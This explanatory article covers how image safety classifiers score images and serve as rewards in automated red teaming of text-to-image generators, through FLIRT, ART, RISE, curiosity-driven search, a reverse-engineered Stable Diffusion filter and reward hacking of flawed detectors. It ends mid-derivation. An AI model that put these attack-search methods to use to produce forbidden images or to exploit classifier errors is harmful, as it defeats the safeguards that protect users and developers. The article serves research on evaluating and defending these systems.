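# Image safety classifiers as the reward signal in automated red teaming of image generators

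## How a classifier's score guides an automated search for harmful images

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written prompt. Anyone can download Stable Diffusion, while OpenAI offers DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2 as online services. Developers and outside researchers red-team these models by deliberately trying to make them produce images their rules forbid, such as nudity, gore or hateful symbols, so that the weaknesses can be fixed. Writing prompts by hand is slow. In automated red teaming, one program writes the prompts and another, the classifier, scores how harmful each picture is.

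The target model is the image generator under test, and the prompt writer is the language model or algorithm that proposes prompts. A classifier is any system that labels or scores an image for harm. Some classifiers are detectors, trained for a fixed set of harms. For example, NudeNet detects nudity, and Q16 sorts images into morally positive and morally negative ones. Others are judges, which are general vision-language models (they take in images and text and answer in text) given written instructions on what to count as a violation. A violation is an image that people applying a stated policy agree breaks that policy, and a classifier's output is only an estimate of their judgment.

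### One turn of the loop

Suppose the search is for graphic violence. The prompt writer produces a prompt, and the target model usually draws it more than once, because the same prompt gives a different picture each time. The classifier scores each picture from 0 to 1, say 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. Those scores change what the prompt writer proposes next, and the loop repeats.

*RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), which describes a search run against several commercial products, generates three images per prompt and keeps the highest score, so one harmful image is enough to make a prompt useful. Most prompts on such products fail or never get past the filters. *RISE* therefore rates each approach by its three best prompts, since an average over all of them would mostly measure how often the approach avoided obvious filtering. This makes the search depend on a few high scores, so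 a few wrong ones can misdirect it.

Searches differ in their machinery, but all of them choose prompts that maximise the expected score:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi,\; y\sim G(x)}\,[R(y)]$$

Here π is the prompt writer, x is a prompt it proposes, G is the target model, y is an image G generates from x, and 𝔼 is the average over many prompts and images. The search raises the reward R(y), which is the classifier's score for y, and the formula has no term for whether y is actually a violation.

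The simplest way to use the score is to pick examples for the language model that writes the prompts. *FLIRT* (2023), by Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, puts a few sample prompts in the model's instructions and replaces weaker samples with high-scoring new prompts. The model itself stays the same, but it has better examples to imitate.

In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm adjusts the model that writes the prompts after each batch, so that prompts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, found that a prompt writer trained only to raise the score ends up repeating a few prompts that work. They added bonuses for randomness and for prompts unlike earlier ones, on top of the usual penalty for straying from natural language. These extra terms all concern the prompt's wording, so when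 the researchers tried the method on Stable Diffusion 2.1, a single classifier for "not safe for work" images was the only part of the reward that depended on the picture.

The score can also come with an explanation. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a judge returns a safe-or-unsafe label, a harm score from −1 to 1, a category and a written reason, separately for the prompt and for the image. A language model reads this output before it writes the next prompt. The search still depends heavily on the score. In a test on one target model and one category, the success rate, as counted by the judge itself, fell from 37.7% to 30.5% when the written reasons were withheld, and to 21.8% when the guidance from the scores was withheld.

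*ART* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) goes further and passes only written advice, not a score, between its models during the run. A vision-language model takes the prompt and the picture and suggests how to change the prompt. But three image detectors had earlier selected the pictures used to train this model, so the formula describes the system only loosely, and the detectors' mistakes can affect it through the training data.

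### Why a machine does the looking

A person could score the images instead of the classifier, but one obstacle is how many there are. Ma and colleagues refine each of 330 prompts over 20 rounds and draw three images per round, which makes 19,800 images for one method on one target model. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports that professional content moderators often have to decide within about 10 to 30 seconds. At that pace, one person would need between 55 and 165 hours without a break to judge all 19,800 images. Ma and colleagues did have people check results afterwards, on 220 prompt-image pairs per method and target.

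The delay in each round matters as well as the total hours of human review. A round of *ART* takes about 20 seconds, including image generation, so waiting for a human verdict could double its length, and a reviewer would have to be present for every round.

Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 content moderators at an international company and found moderate to severe psychological distress in 24.4% of those surveyed. Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored about four and a half points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less often. A one-off survey cannot establish that viewing the material caused the distress, though the pattern matches earlier surveys. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues note in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (2026) that moderators who view streams of traumatic material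 also report anxiety, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

Red-teamers may be worse off than moderators in one respect, because they create the material themselves. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) collects accounts of guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts among red-teamers. There is less direct evidence for red-teamers than for moderators, and the paper also cites a study by the AI company Anthropic in which testers felt positively about the work. Still, if a classifier could review 20,000 images, that would be better than having a person do it.

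### Three jobs, often one system

Classifiers have three separate uses around an image generator. They can filter a product's output, blocking pictures before the user sees them. Stable Diffusion, for instance, comes with a safety filter that covers 20 sensitive concepts (Qu, Shen and colleagues, *UnsafeBench*, 2024). Classifiers can also supply the reward that guides an automated search for harmful images, and they can measure the success rate that a paper reports at the end.

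The same systems are used to filter a generator's images, guide the search, and measure its success. Qu and colleagues note that researchers routinely use Q16 and NudeNet to measure how safe image generators are, and Mehrabi and colleagues use both for the reward and the final count. *ART* includes Stable Diffusion's own filter among the detectors that decide whether an attack succeeded. Ma and colleagues state that guidance and assessment should be kept separate, but they use Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, both as the judge in their search loop and as one of their three measures of success.

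Using the same classifier as both the filter and the reward mostly wastes effort, because the filter has already removed the images that would have scored highly. Using the same classifier as both the reward and the final measure is worse, because the result looks like success. For example, if the classifier mistakes red paint for blood, it pushes the search towards more red paint and then counts each painted wall as a violation. The final count repeats the error that guided the search, so it cannot reveal reward hacking, in which the reward rises without an increase in what it was meant to measure.

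Ma and colleagues' results for FLUX, a downloadable image generator, show how much the choice of measure matters. Their method's success rate was 58.7% when measured with Gemma3-4B, 49.6% with LLaVA Guard (a vision-language model adapted for image safety) and 1.2% with Google's SafeSearch, which covers only a narrow range of harms. It was 11% by majority vote of three human annotators. The four rates do not share a denominator, because the human figure comes from a sample and the annotators also judged for themselves whether each prompt looked innocent, but the gap between 58.7% and 11% is still too wide to ignore.

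Using a different classifier to count successes helps only if it makes different mistakes from the one that guided the search. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reran an experiment on text models in which one scorer picks the best response and another decides whether it succeeded. Using a single model for both steps raised the success rate only modestly, but this may be because the two scorers share their errors, as they had the same kind of training on data from the same source.

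Hong and colleagues also worried about this, so they compared their text reward's scores with those of two other toxicity classifiers. The correlations were 0.95 and 0.92, and they concluded that the prompt writer had not overfitted to one classifier. But agreement among similar classifiers is weak evidence that any of them is right. When they had GPT-4 label a sample of the responses, about 21% were toxic according to the reward classifier but not according to GPT-4.

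### Counting the errors

A small invented example illustrates the standard measures. A search has produced 100 images, and people who looked at all of them found 10 violations. The classifier has scored the same images, and its users have set a threshold score above which an image counts as harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
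| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The 9 harmless images that the classifier flagged are false positives, and the 3 violations that it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged images that are violations, here 7 of 16, or 44%. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags, here 7 of 10, or 70%. The base rate is the share of all images that are violations, here 10%. Raising the threshold usually increases precision but lowers recall.

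The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts or images that count as successes. By this classifier, with images as the denominator, it is 16%. The true figure is 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relation, where α is the true success rate and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless images that the classifier flags (9 of 90, or 10%):

$$\text{expected ASR} = \text{recall}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

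With the numbers above, the expected ASR is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 16%. If the developer improves the product so that only 2% of images are violations, and the classifier's error rates stay the same, the expected ASR falls to 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98, or 11.2%. Violations have fallen by 80%, but the reported rate has fallen by only 30%. Precision has dropped to 12.5%, which means seven of every eight flagged images are mistakes, so a classifier that was tolerable on a permissive model can become nearly useless once the model is well defended.

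Judge errors also distort comparisons between target models. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which attacks on two systems actually succeed half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the expected attack success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge overcounts successes on one system and undercounts them on the other.

The denominator can affect the attack success rate (ASR) as much as the classifier does. Suppose each image has an independent 16% chance of being flagged. If a prompt counts as a success when any one of its three images is flagged, the ASR is 1 − 0.84³, or 41%, with the same target model. In an extreme case from *ART*, a rival method, Groot, supplied 33 prompts in the sexual category, and the prompt filters passed two as safe. Both led to images that the detectors flagged, so the success rate was 100% of the safe prompts, or 6% of all prompts.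 An ASR therefore means little unless the reader knows which classifier and denominator were used. With the denominator held fixed, Kharlapenko and colleagues' best run for nudity on DALL·E 3 scored 24.4% by their judge and 13.3% after people had confirmed the images.

People disagree too, and so the row totals in the table are softer than they look. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several annotators on a scale where 0 is the level that chance would produce and 1 is full agreement:

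$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

P_o is the share of annotator pairs that agree, and P_e is the share that would agree by chance. Suppose annotators mark 10% of images as violations and pairs of them agree on 90% of images. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.1² + 0.9², or 82%, so kappa is only 0.44. Qu and colleagues reached 0.47, conventionally considered moderate, on 12,932 images, with two annotators labelling every image and a third joining when they disagreed. Kharlapenko and colleagues report 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity and 0.24 for hateful or dehumanising images. A precision figure for hate therefore relies on labels for which annotator agreement is only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect.

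### Where researchers part ways

Some researchers, including Mehrabi and colleagues, use existing detectors unmodified because this makes the search fully automatic and follows earlier practice. Others combine several detectors, as in *ART*, so that one may catch what another misses. Kharlapenko and colleagues guide the search only with a calibrated judge, whose criterion and threshold they chose by comparison with human labels. Still others rely on people to judge harm, as Google did in Adversarial Nibbler, which asked the public for innocent-looking prompts and had humans assess the images.

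These views differ on how often the classifiers are wrong about generated images, whether a search drifts towards those errors and raises the reward without finding more violations, and which harms nobody searches for because no detector for them exists.

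## How each detector and judge turns an image into a score

These disagreements arise partly because the classifiers detect different things. NudeNet finds body parts. Q16 and several others turn the whole image into a list of numbers and compare it with stored lists. A judge receives a written definition of harm along with the image. Most of them can produce a score between 0 and 1, but an image that scores 0.8 on one may have little in common with an image that scores 0.8 on another.

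### NudeNet

Version 2 of notAI-tech's *NudeNet* has two models. The whole-image model returns a probability that the picture is sexually explicit. The body-part model draws boxes around body parts and gives each box a label and a confidence score.

notAI-tech trained its first body-part model on 12,000 images that people had labelled. For version 2 it used 160,000 images that software had labelled, partly from heat maps of the regions a classification model had responded to, so that model's mistakes may have carried over. Qu and colleagues give the same figure of roughly 160,000 for the whole-image model, and the two accounts don't quite fit together. They class the training data as real-world, meaning that it did not come from image generators, but it includes drawings and pornographic anime as well as photographs.

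The documentation for version 3.4.2 of notAI-tech's *NudeNet* covers only the body-part model. The model is built on YOLOv8, an object-detection network, and by default it processes images at 320 by 320 pixels. At that size, something 30 pixels across in a 1,024-pixel image shrinks to about 9 pixels. The model's 18 labels include exposed breasts and genitals, but also faces, covered breasts, bare feet and bare armpits, so whoever uses it has to choose which labels count as nudity.

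The score measures how confident the model is that a box contains the named part. It doesn't measure how explicit the picture is. notAI-tech's documentation prints the output for one sample image:

| Label | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Belly, exposed | 0.851 |
| Face, female | 0.803 |
| Breast, exposed | 0.796 |
| Breast, exposed | 0.771 |
| Armpits, exposed | 0.701 |
| Genitals, exposed | 0.680 |

If only breasts, genitals, buttocks and the anus count as nudity, the image has three nudity detections at a threshold of 0.6 and none at 0.8, so at 0.8 it is classified as harmless. If bare bellies also count, the image is classified as nude even at 0.8, because the belly detection passes that threshold.

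Published thresholds vary. *AutoPrompt* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts an image as unsafe when NudeNet's "unsafe percentage" exceeds 0.45, a threshold taken from an earlier paper led by Zhi-Yi Chin. Chin's later paper, *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay* (Chin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), uses a stricter threshold, requiring either a score above 0.8 from the whole-image model or a sensitive part found by the body-part model. An image with an unsafe score of 0.6 is a success under the first rule, but under the second only if the body-part model also finds a sensitive part. The later paper uses a lower cut-off of 0.6 to decide which prompts to keep as examples, so an image can influence the search without counting as a success.

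Several 2026 papers on removing unwanted concepts from image generators, or restoring them, use a NudeNet threshold of 0.6. *GEM* (2026) took that value from earlier work but used 0.2 to black out body parts in its own illustrations, because a missed body part would upset readers and an unnecessary black box would do no harm. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) used 0.8 to offset NudeNet's false positives.

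Papers that use the same 0.6 threshold can still count different labels. *SHIFT* (2026) counts nine exposed parts, including feet, armpits and the belly, so a confidently detected bare foot counts. It also reports the number of detections instead of the number of images, so the sample image above counts as five. *Concept Score Relearning* (2026) computes two success rates from the same images at the same threshold, a strict one for explicit nudity and a permissive one for exposed skin more broadly. On the image generator FLUX.1-dev, the permissive rate was substantially higher even before anyone had altered the model.

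NudeNet detects only what it has labels for. It has no labels for blood, weapons, swastikas or sexual acts themselves. It also can't mark a nude as a medical illustration or a statue. *Concept Score Relearning* adds that NudeNet can miss explicit images in which the relevant body region is small, partly hidden or facing away.

Some newer detectors try to grade severity. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) uses one from Freepik, trained on 100,000 images with synthetic labels, that sorts pictures into neutral, low, medium and high. The paper separately measures what share of a visible person is bare skin, leaving facial skin out of the numerator because portraits would otherwise score too high. This measure is fine for studying how generators dress people, but it would make a poor reward because a swimmer would still score high.

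### CLIP, and the detectors built on it

Most of the other detectors start from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on more than 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web. One part of CLIP turns an image into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers), and another turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both parts so that the vectors for an image and its own caption point in more similar directions than those for mismatched pairs. After training, CLIP can compare any image with any phrase.

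The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\mathrm{sim}(x,z)=\frac{x\cdot z}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert}$$

Here x is the image vector, z is the text vector, x·z is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

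Q16 makes two such comparisons, one with a vector for "morally negative" and one with a vector for "morally positive". In an invented example with three-entry vectors, the image is (2, 1, 2), the negative vector is (1, 2, 2) and the positive vector is (2, 2, −1), all of length 3. The image's similarity to the negative vector is (2 + 2 + 4)/9, or 0.89, and its similarity to the positive vector is (4 + 2 − 2)/9, or 0.44. The image is closer to the negative vector, so Q16 labels it negative.

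Liu and colleagues and Chin and colleagues stop there and use the label for violence. A search that wants a graded reward needs a further step, the softmax function, which turns the two similarities into probabilities:

$$p_{\text{neg}}=\frac{e^{0.89}}{e^{0.89}+e^{0.44}}\approx 0.61$$

Software built on CLIP commonly multiplies the similarities by a constant before this step. If the constant is 10, the same image keeps its label, but its score rises to 0.99. The threshold of 0.7 that *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* sets for Q16 can therefore only be interpreted together with that constant, and it isn't comparable to a threshold of 0.7 on NudeNet.

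#### Where Q16's two vectors come from

Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, began with sentences of the form "This image is about something negative" and its positive counterpart. They then trained the two text vectors to separate a set of rated photographs, leaving CLIP itself unchanged. Because there was so little to learn, training on sixty photographs was enough to classify over 90% of unseen ones from the same collection correctly.

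That collection is the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), which Crone, Bode and colleagues (2018) built for psychology experiments. It holds 2,941 photographs, which 2,716 American online workers and Australian undergraduates rated on a scale from 1 (immoral) to 5 (moral). Individual raters agreed only fairly well about morality, but averages over many raters were reliable.

Schramowski and colleagues used the 962 photographs with an average rating below 2.5 as negative examples and the 712 above 3.5 as positive ones, leaving out the 1,267 in the middle. Q16 was therefore not trained on morally neutral pictures and has no neutral label for them. Its accuracy of about 96% on SMID applies only to photographs about which people had fairly clear feelings.

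Crone and colleagues had also screened out cartoons, famous people, logos and any picture whose meaning depended on reading text. Much of what image generators produce falls into these categories. The exclusions may matter less than they seem to, because CLIP had already learned from web images of every sort before Q16's developers used it. When they ran Q16 on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million pictures of objects and animals, it picked out swastikas, Ku Klux Klan uniforms and offensive writing.

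It also flagged 797 gas masks, 783 guillotines, 554 ticks and 397 spiders. In all, it flagged 40,501 images, or 3% of the collection. Most people would probably agree that guillotines have negative associations, but a photograph of one doesn't break any image generator's rules. Q16 is named after a question in a standard form for documenting datasets, about whether the data might offend, threaten or upset someone who views it. Its developers built it to find candidate images for a person to check. They advised against deleting images based on its flags alone, since these may mainly reflect the moral views of SMID's 2,716 raters.

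#### The Stable Diffusion filter

The safety filter that comes with Stable Diffusion does the same arithmetic with vectors made from words, so it needs no rated photographs. It stores 17 vectors for sensitive concepts, each with its own threshold, and blocks an image if its similarity to any of them exceeds that threshold. Three more vectors represent depictions of children. If an image is close to one of these, the filter lowers the other 17 thresholds but doesn't block the image for that reason alone. Qu and colleagues count all 20 vectors as concepts.

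If the image from the example above has a similarity of 0.89 to one of the 17 concepts, and the threshold is 0.90, the image passes. If it is also close to one of the three child-related vectors and the threshold drops to 0.85, the filter blocks it.

The filter's developers published the vectors but withheld the words behind them, to spare users the explicit language. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) worked out the words by comparing the vectors with those of candidate terms, recovering 15 of the 17 exactly and the other two very nearly. All 17 are sexual, so the filter has no vector for violent images without sexual content.

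CLIP's associations can also make the filter block images that a person could not have predicted from its list of 17 concepts. Rando and colleagues found that it blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when they replaced him with Joe Biden or an unnamed man.

#### Detectors with a trained head

Another way to use CLIP is to feed the image vector into a small trained component called a head. LAION, whose web-scraped datasets were used to train Stable Diffusion, has a detector of this kind. Its head is a small neural network trained on part of the LAION-400M dataset, and it responds mainly to nudity and sexual content. LAION uses the scores to mark explicit images in its datasets.

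The Multi-Headed Safety Classifier has five heads, for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images. Each head multiplies the numbers in the image vector by learned weights and adds up the results. A search for hateful images can use the hate head alone, whereas Q16 would reward an image of a guillotine just as readily as a hateful one. The heads learned from only 800 labelled images, but all of those came from image generators, while Q16 and the LAION detector learned from real-world images.

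All four of these detectors first condense the whole picture into a single CLIP vector. A small detail may barely change that vector, while NudeNet's body-part model would draw a box around it. Because all four start from CLIP vectors, their mistakes may also overlap.

Detectors can differ widely in how many images they count as unsafe. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) expanded 1,000 human-written prompts into 27,650 and ran them through five image generators, producing more than 138,000 images. On average, NudeNet counted 31% of the images as unsafe, a Stable Diffusion NSFW detector 36%, and Q16 12%. Only a quarter of the original prompts were for sexual content, with the rest split equally between bias, hate and violence, so some of the images NudeNet flagged must have come from prompts that began in those other categories. The generators may add nudity unprompted,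 or NudeNet may flag it where there is none, and the percentages alone aren't enough to tell which.

### Models that take a written definition

LLaVA, an open vision-language model, encodes the image with CLIP and passes the result to a language model that can follow instructions about the image.

Developers can turn such a model into a specialised safety classifier by training it further on labelled images. Qu and colleagues made PerspectiveVision this way, training LLaVA on their own benchmark of real and generated images, which covers 11 categories of harm. Better-known classifiers of the same general type are Google's ShieldGemma 2 and LlavaGuard, which comes from the Technical University of Darmstadt, as does Q16.

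Such a model can give different results in different hands. *KidsNanny* (2026) tested ShieldGemma 2 on sexual images from Qu and colleagues' benchmark and got an F1 score of 76.7%. ShieldGemma 2's own developers had reported 64.2%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

In the earlier invented example, precision is 44% and recall is 70%, so F1 is 54%. *KidsNanny* suggests that the gap between the two ShieldGemma results may come from the threshold, the wording of the instructions or the choice of test images. With NudeNet, such a gap could come only from the threshold or the choice of test images.

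#### General models as judges

A judge does not need specialised training. *GEM*, for instance, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether generated images contained Pikachu, for which no established detector exists. The instructions required a yes or no answer, with "no" whenever the model was unsure. Like a high threshold, that last condition should reduce false positives and increase false negatives, but the final percentage does not show that it was applied.

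The instructions can also ask for a score and a reason. For graphic violence, they might define 0 as no injury, 0.5 as visible blood without a wound and 1 as a severe open wound, and ask for a one-sentence explanation. Given a picture of a man covered in red paint, a good judge might return 0.1 with the explanation that the liquid is paint, since he is holding a brush. The judge in Ma and colleagues' search loop works similarly. Qu and colleagues' conventional detectors cannot output such an explanation.

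The judge's stated reason makes errors easier for a person to spot, although a model can give a plausible reason for a wrong score. The judge generates a score such as "0.8" as text, like the rest of its answer, so people would not necessarily confirm its verdict on 80% of the images that receive that score. Checking this requires comparing the scores with human labels.

#### When the definition is a text

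To make NudeNet detect blood, a developer would have to collect and label images of blood, then retrain the model. Moving Q16's boundary requires a new set of rated photographs, but a developer can change a judge's criteria by writing a new sentence. This is a big practical advantage for red-teaming, because image generators have different rules and those rules change. Unlike Q16's two learned vectors, a written definition can also include exceptions, such as allowing nudity in medical illustrations, and anyone can read it.

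The drawback is that the score depends partly on how the instructions are worded. Qu and colleagues tried three sets of instructions on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. The first only asked whether the image was safe or unsafe, and the model's overall F1 was 0.61. Adding definitions of the harmful categories raised it to 0.68. Telling the model to disregard its own idea of an unsafe image and use only the supplied one raised it to 0.71. This last gain suggests that the model had partly applied its own standard even when given the definitions.

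Two papers can therefore both report results "by GPT-4V" but measure different things. Success rates are hard to interpret without the full instructions and model version for a judge, or the labels and threshold for NudeNet.

Free-text answers also have to be converted into labels. Qu and colleagues trained a small language model to sort the answers into safe, unsafe and uncertain. They counted refusals to answer as unsafe, reasoning that the image must have triggered the judge's own safeguards. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but in a search it would reward the prompt writer whenever the judge refuses, whatever the reason.

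### How Q16 and NudeNet became the standard pair

In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) wanted to reduce the inappropriate material that Stable Diffusion produced. To measure it, they assembled I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), a set of 4,703 prompts that real users had written for image generators. Q16 was an obvious choice for scoring the images, since it covers many kinds of harm and Schramowski had led its development. But Q16's training data, SMID, contains little or no nudity, so they added NudeNet and counted an image as inappropriate if either detector flagged it.

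Later researchers reused the prompts and the detectors together. I2P also includes detector scores for each prompt, and both Liu et al. and Chin et al. choose their nudity prompts from those with a nudity percentage above zero. Detector scores therefore helped determine which prompts they tested, and a later detector reading determined whether the test had succeeded.

The rule for combining NudeNet and Q16 has changed over time. Both of these papers use NudeNet only for nudity and Q16 only for violence, whereas the original rule counted an image as inappropriate if either classifier flagged it. *SHIFT* keeps the original rule but applies it with its own list of nine body parts, so an image from a violence prompt can count as inappropriate because NudeNet detects feet. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses Q16 as a lightweight second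 signal alongside NudeNet.

NudeNet and Q16 have remained in use partly because small detectors are fast and partly because new results need something to be compared with. *Concept Score Relearning* uses the strict count as its main measure but also reports the permissive count so that readers can compare its results with earlier work. By November 2026, *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* was calling NudeNet and Q16 "legacy detectors" and using them to re-score images that a vision-language judge had already assessed.

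Comparability is a fair reason to keep reporting the old numbers, but a weaker reason to use them to guide a search. Q16's developers expected a person to check whatever it flagged, and in an automated loop the prompt writer moves on before anyone can check.

The table lists the main detectors and judges. For detectors built on CLIP, the training images listed do not include those used to train CLIP.

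| Instrument | Training images | Harms covered | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet, whole-image model | About 160,000, real-world, including drawings | Sexually explicit content | Probability of "unsafe" |
| NudeNet, body-part model | 160,000 with automatic labels (version 2) | Nudity | Labelled boxes, each with a confidence score |
| Freepik detector | 100,000 with synthetic labels | Sexual content | Neutral, low, medium or high |
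| Q16 | 1,674 rated photographs from SMID | "Morally negative" content, with little or no nudity in training | Negative or positive, or a probability |
| Stable Diffusion filter | None; 17 concept vectors made from words | Sexual content | Block or pass |
| LAION detector | Part of LAION-400M | Mainly nudity and sexual content | One score |
| Multi-Headed Safety Classifier | 800 generated images | Sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political content | One result per category |
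| PerspectiveVision | Labelled real and generated images from Qu and colleagues' benchmark | 11 categories | Category of harm |
| Prompted judge, such as Gemini or GPT-4V | No images specific to the task | Whatever the instructions define | Yes or no, or a score with a reason |

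## The case for using ready-made classifiers as they are

Most researchers who guide a search with unmodified NudeNet and Q16 know that both detectors make mistakes. They argue that a search only needs a signal that is right on average, and that these two detectors provide one using almost no resources.

Both detectors are free and small enough to run beside the image generator. A downloaded detector also stays the same until somebody replaces it, so the same image should get the same score next year. By contrast, a company can update or withdraw a judge it offers online.

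Using the same detectors across papers makes results easier to compare and makes it harder for researchers to pick a detector that favors their own method. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025), which tests a way of making image generators safer, follows earlier work in counting an image as unsafe if either of two detectors flags it. *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (2026) uses NudeNet and notes that red-teaming tools have widely adopted it. Papers set different thresholds, however, so researchers still have some room to choose one that favors their method. *Beyond the Safety Tax* uses 0.7 for NudeNet and calls this common practice.

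Ready-made detectors also spare people from looking at the images, and an automated search means they don't have to write the prompts. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects of red-teaming, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

There is some evidence that the detectors are right on average. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) compared Q16's safety scores for violence with those of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, across various image generators and settings. The correlation was 0.943, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained image generators to avoid harmful pictures, using a reward based on NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service. When the researchers scored the results again with Q16,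 which was not part of the reward, the methods ranked in the same order, with theirs still ahead.

Both results compare averages over many images. Two classifiers can rank the same generator as safer and still flag different images as harmful, and a red-teaming search depends on the scores of individual images, especially the highest ones. False positives also matter more in red teaming because the search maximizes the score, so a harmless image with a high score is counted as a successful attack. Training a safer generator minimizes the score, so a false positive only makes the generator avoid some harmless images.

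### FLIRT as a worked case

*FLIRT*, which Mehrabi and colleagues at Amazon first posted in August 2023, uses NudeNet and Q16 unmodified both for the reward and for the final count of successful attacks. The prompt writer was GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, and the targets were Stable Diffusion 1.4 and four "safe" variants of it, so the success rates have little bearing on current products. The paper is still worth studying because it also tests what happens when the classifiers make mistakes.

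Amazon (2025) later adapted the loop for its Nova models so that it could repeat red-teaming and do more of it. The company started from prompts that human evaluators had chosen, and it also used its own red team and outside firms. For Nova 2, Amazon extended the system to more languages, several media and AI agents. Amazon does not name the classifier that scores the responses in its account of either version, so the company may no longer use NudeNet and Q16 for this.

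#### The scoring rule

*FLIRT* keeps a short list of example prompts for the prompt writer to imitate, four of them in the main experiments. The total score of a list X of m prompts is

$$S(X)=\sum_{l=1}^{m}\left[N(x_l)+Q(x_l)\right]$$

Here N(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities, according to NudeNet and Q16 respectively, that the image made from prompt x is unsafe. When either detector flags the image made from a new prompt, that prompt replaces the lowest-scoring one on the list only if it scores higher, so each replacement raises the total.

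Suppose the four prompts score 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6, for a total of 4.2. A new prompt produces an image that NudeNet scores at 0.1 and Q16 at 0.9, which add up to 1.0. That is higher than 0.6, so the new prompt replaces the weakest one and the total rises to 4.6.

Adding the two probabilities favors images that trigger both detectors. Such an image can score almost 2, while a gory picture of fully clothed people can hardly score more than 1, because NudeNet adds almost nothing. The list will therefore tend to fill up with prompts for images that combine nudity with something Q16 classifies as negative, although either one alone counts as a success at the end. The sum also gives 0.6 from NudeNet the same weight as 0.6 from Q16, even though Q16's probabilities depend on an arbitrary scaling constant.

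#### The results

Mehrabi and colleagues ran the search for 1,000 rounds from each of three sets of starting prompts. They counted a prompt as successful if either detector gave its image a probability above 0.5. On ordinary Stable Diffusion, an average of 85.2% of prompts succeeded with the scoring rule, against 33.6% with Stochastic Few Shot, an earlier sampling method. That method generates 1,000 prompts, draws new examples from them with a preference for high scores, then generates 1,000 more. Both methods choose examples using the same two detectors, but *FLIRT* can update its examples after every image.

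| Target model | *FLIRT*, scoring rule | Earlier sampling method |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 85.2% | 33.6% |
| Safe variant, weak | 79.4% | 34.4% |
| Safe variant, medium | 90.8% | 23.9% |
| Safe variant, strong | 84.6% | 18.6% |
| Safe variant, maximum | 41.0% | 14.1% |

The lead on ordinary Stable Diffusion is large, even though results varied considerably with the starting prompts (the standard deviation was about 14 percentage points for both methods). It is less clear how many actual violations the lead reflects. Chin and colleagues later found that a threshold of 0.5 on NudeNet's whole-image model gave many false alarms. Repeated prompts also inflate the rates. On the medium variant, only 30.8% of the prompts were unique, so at least 600 of the roughly 908 successes per 1,000 prompts were repeats.

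The two methods probably don't produce false positives at the same rate, because *FLIRT* selects much more strongly for whatever the detectors score highly. If the rates were equal, the comparison between the methods would hold even with a fair number of false positives.

### What happened when the labels were wrong

To test whether classifier errors affected their findings, Mehrabi and colleagues randomly flipped 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels between "safe" and "unsafe" and reran the searches. The scoring rule's success rates were 89.0%, 87.9% and 77.6%, respectively, and it beat every other strategy at each error rate. They concluded that their results were robust to imperfect classifiers.

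These runs used only the first set of starting prompts, so the right baseline is the 93.2% success rate for that set with no flipped labels, not the 85.2% average over three sets.

A little algebra explains why the search held up so well. Suppose a classifier gives an image the score s. A random flip at rate e leaves the score alone with probability 1 − e and turns it into 1 − s with probability e, so the expected score is

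$$(1-e)\,s+e\,(1-s)=(1-2e)\,s+e$$

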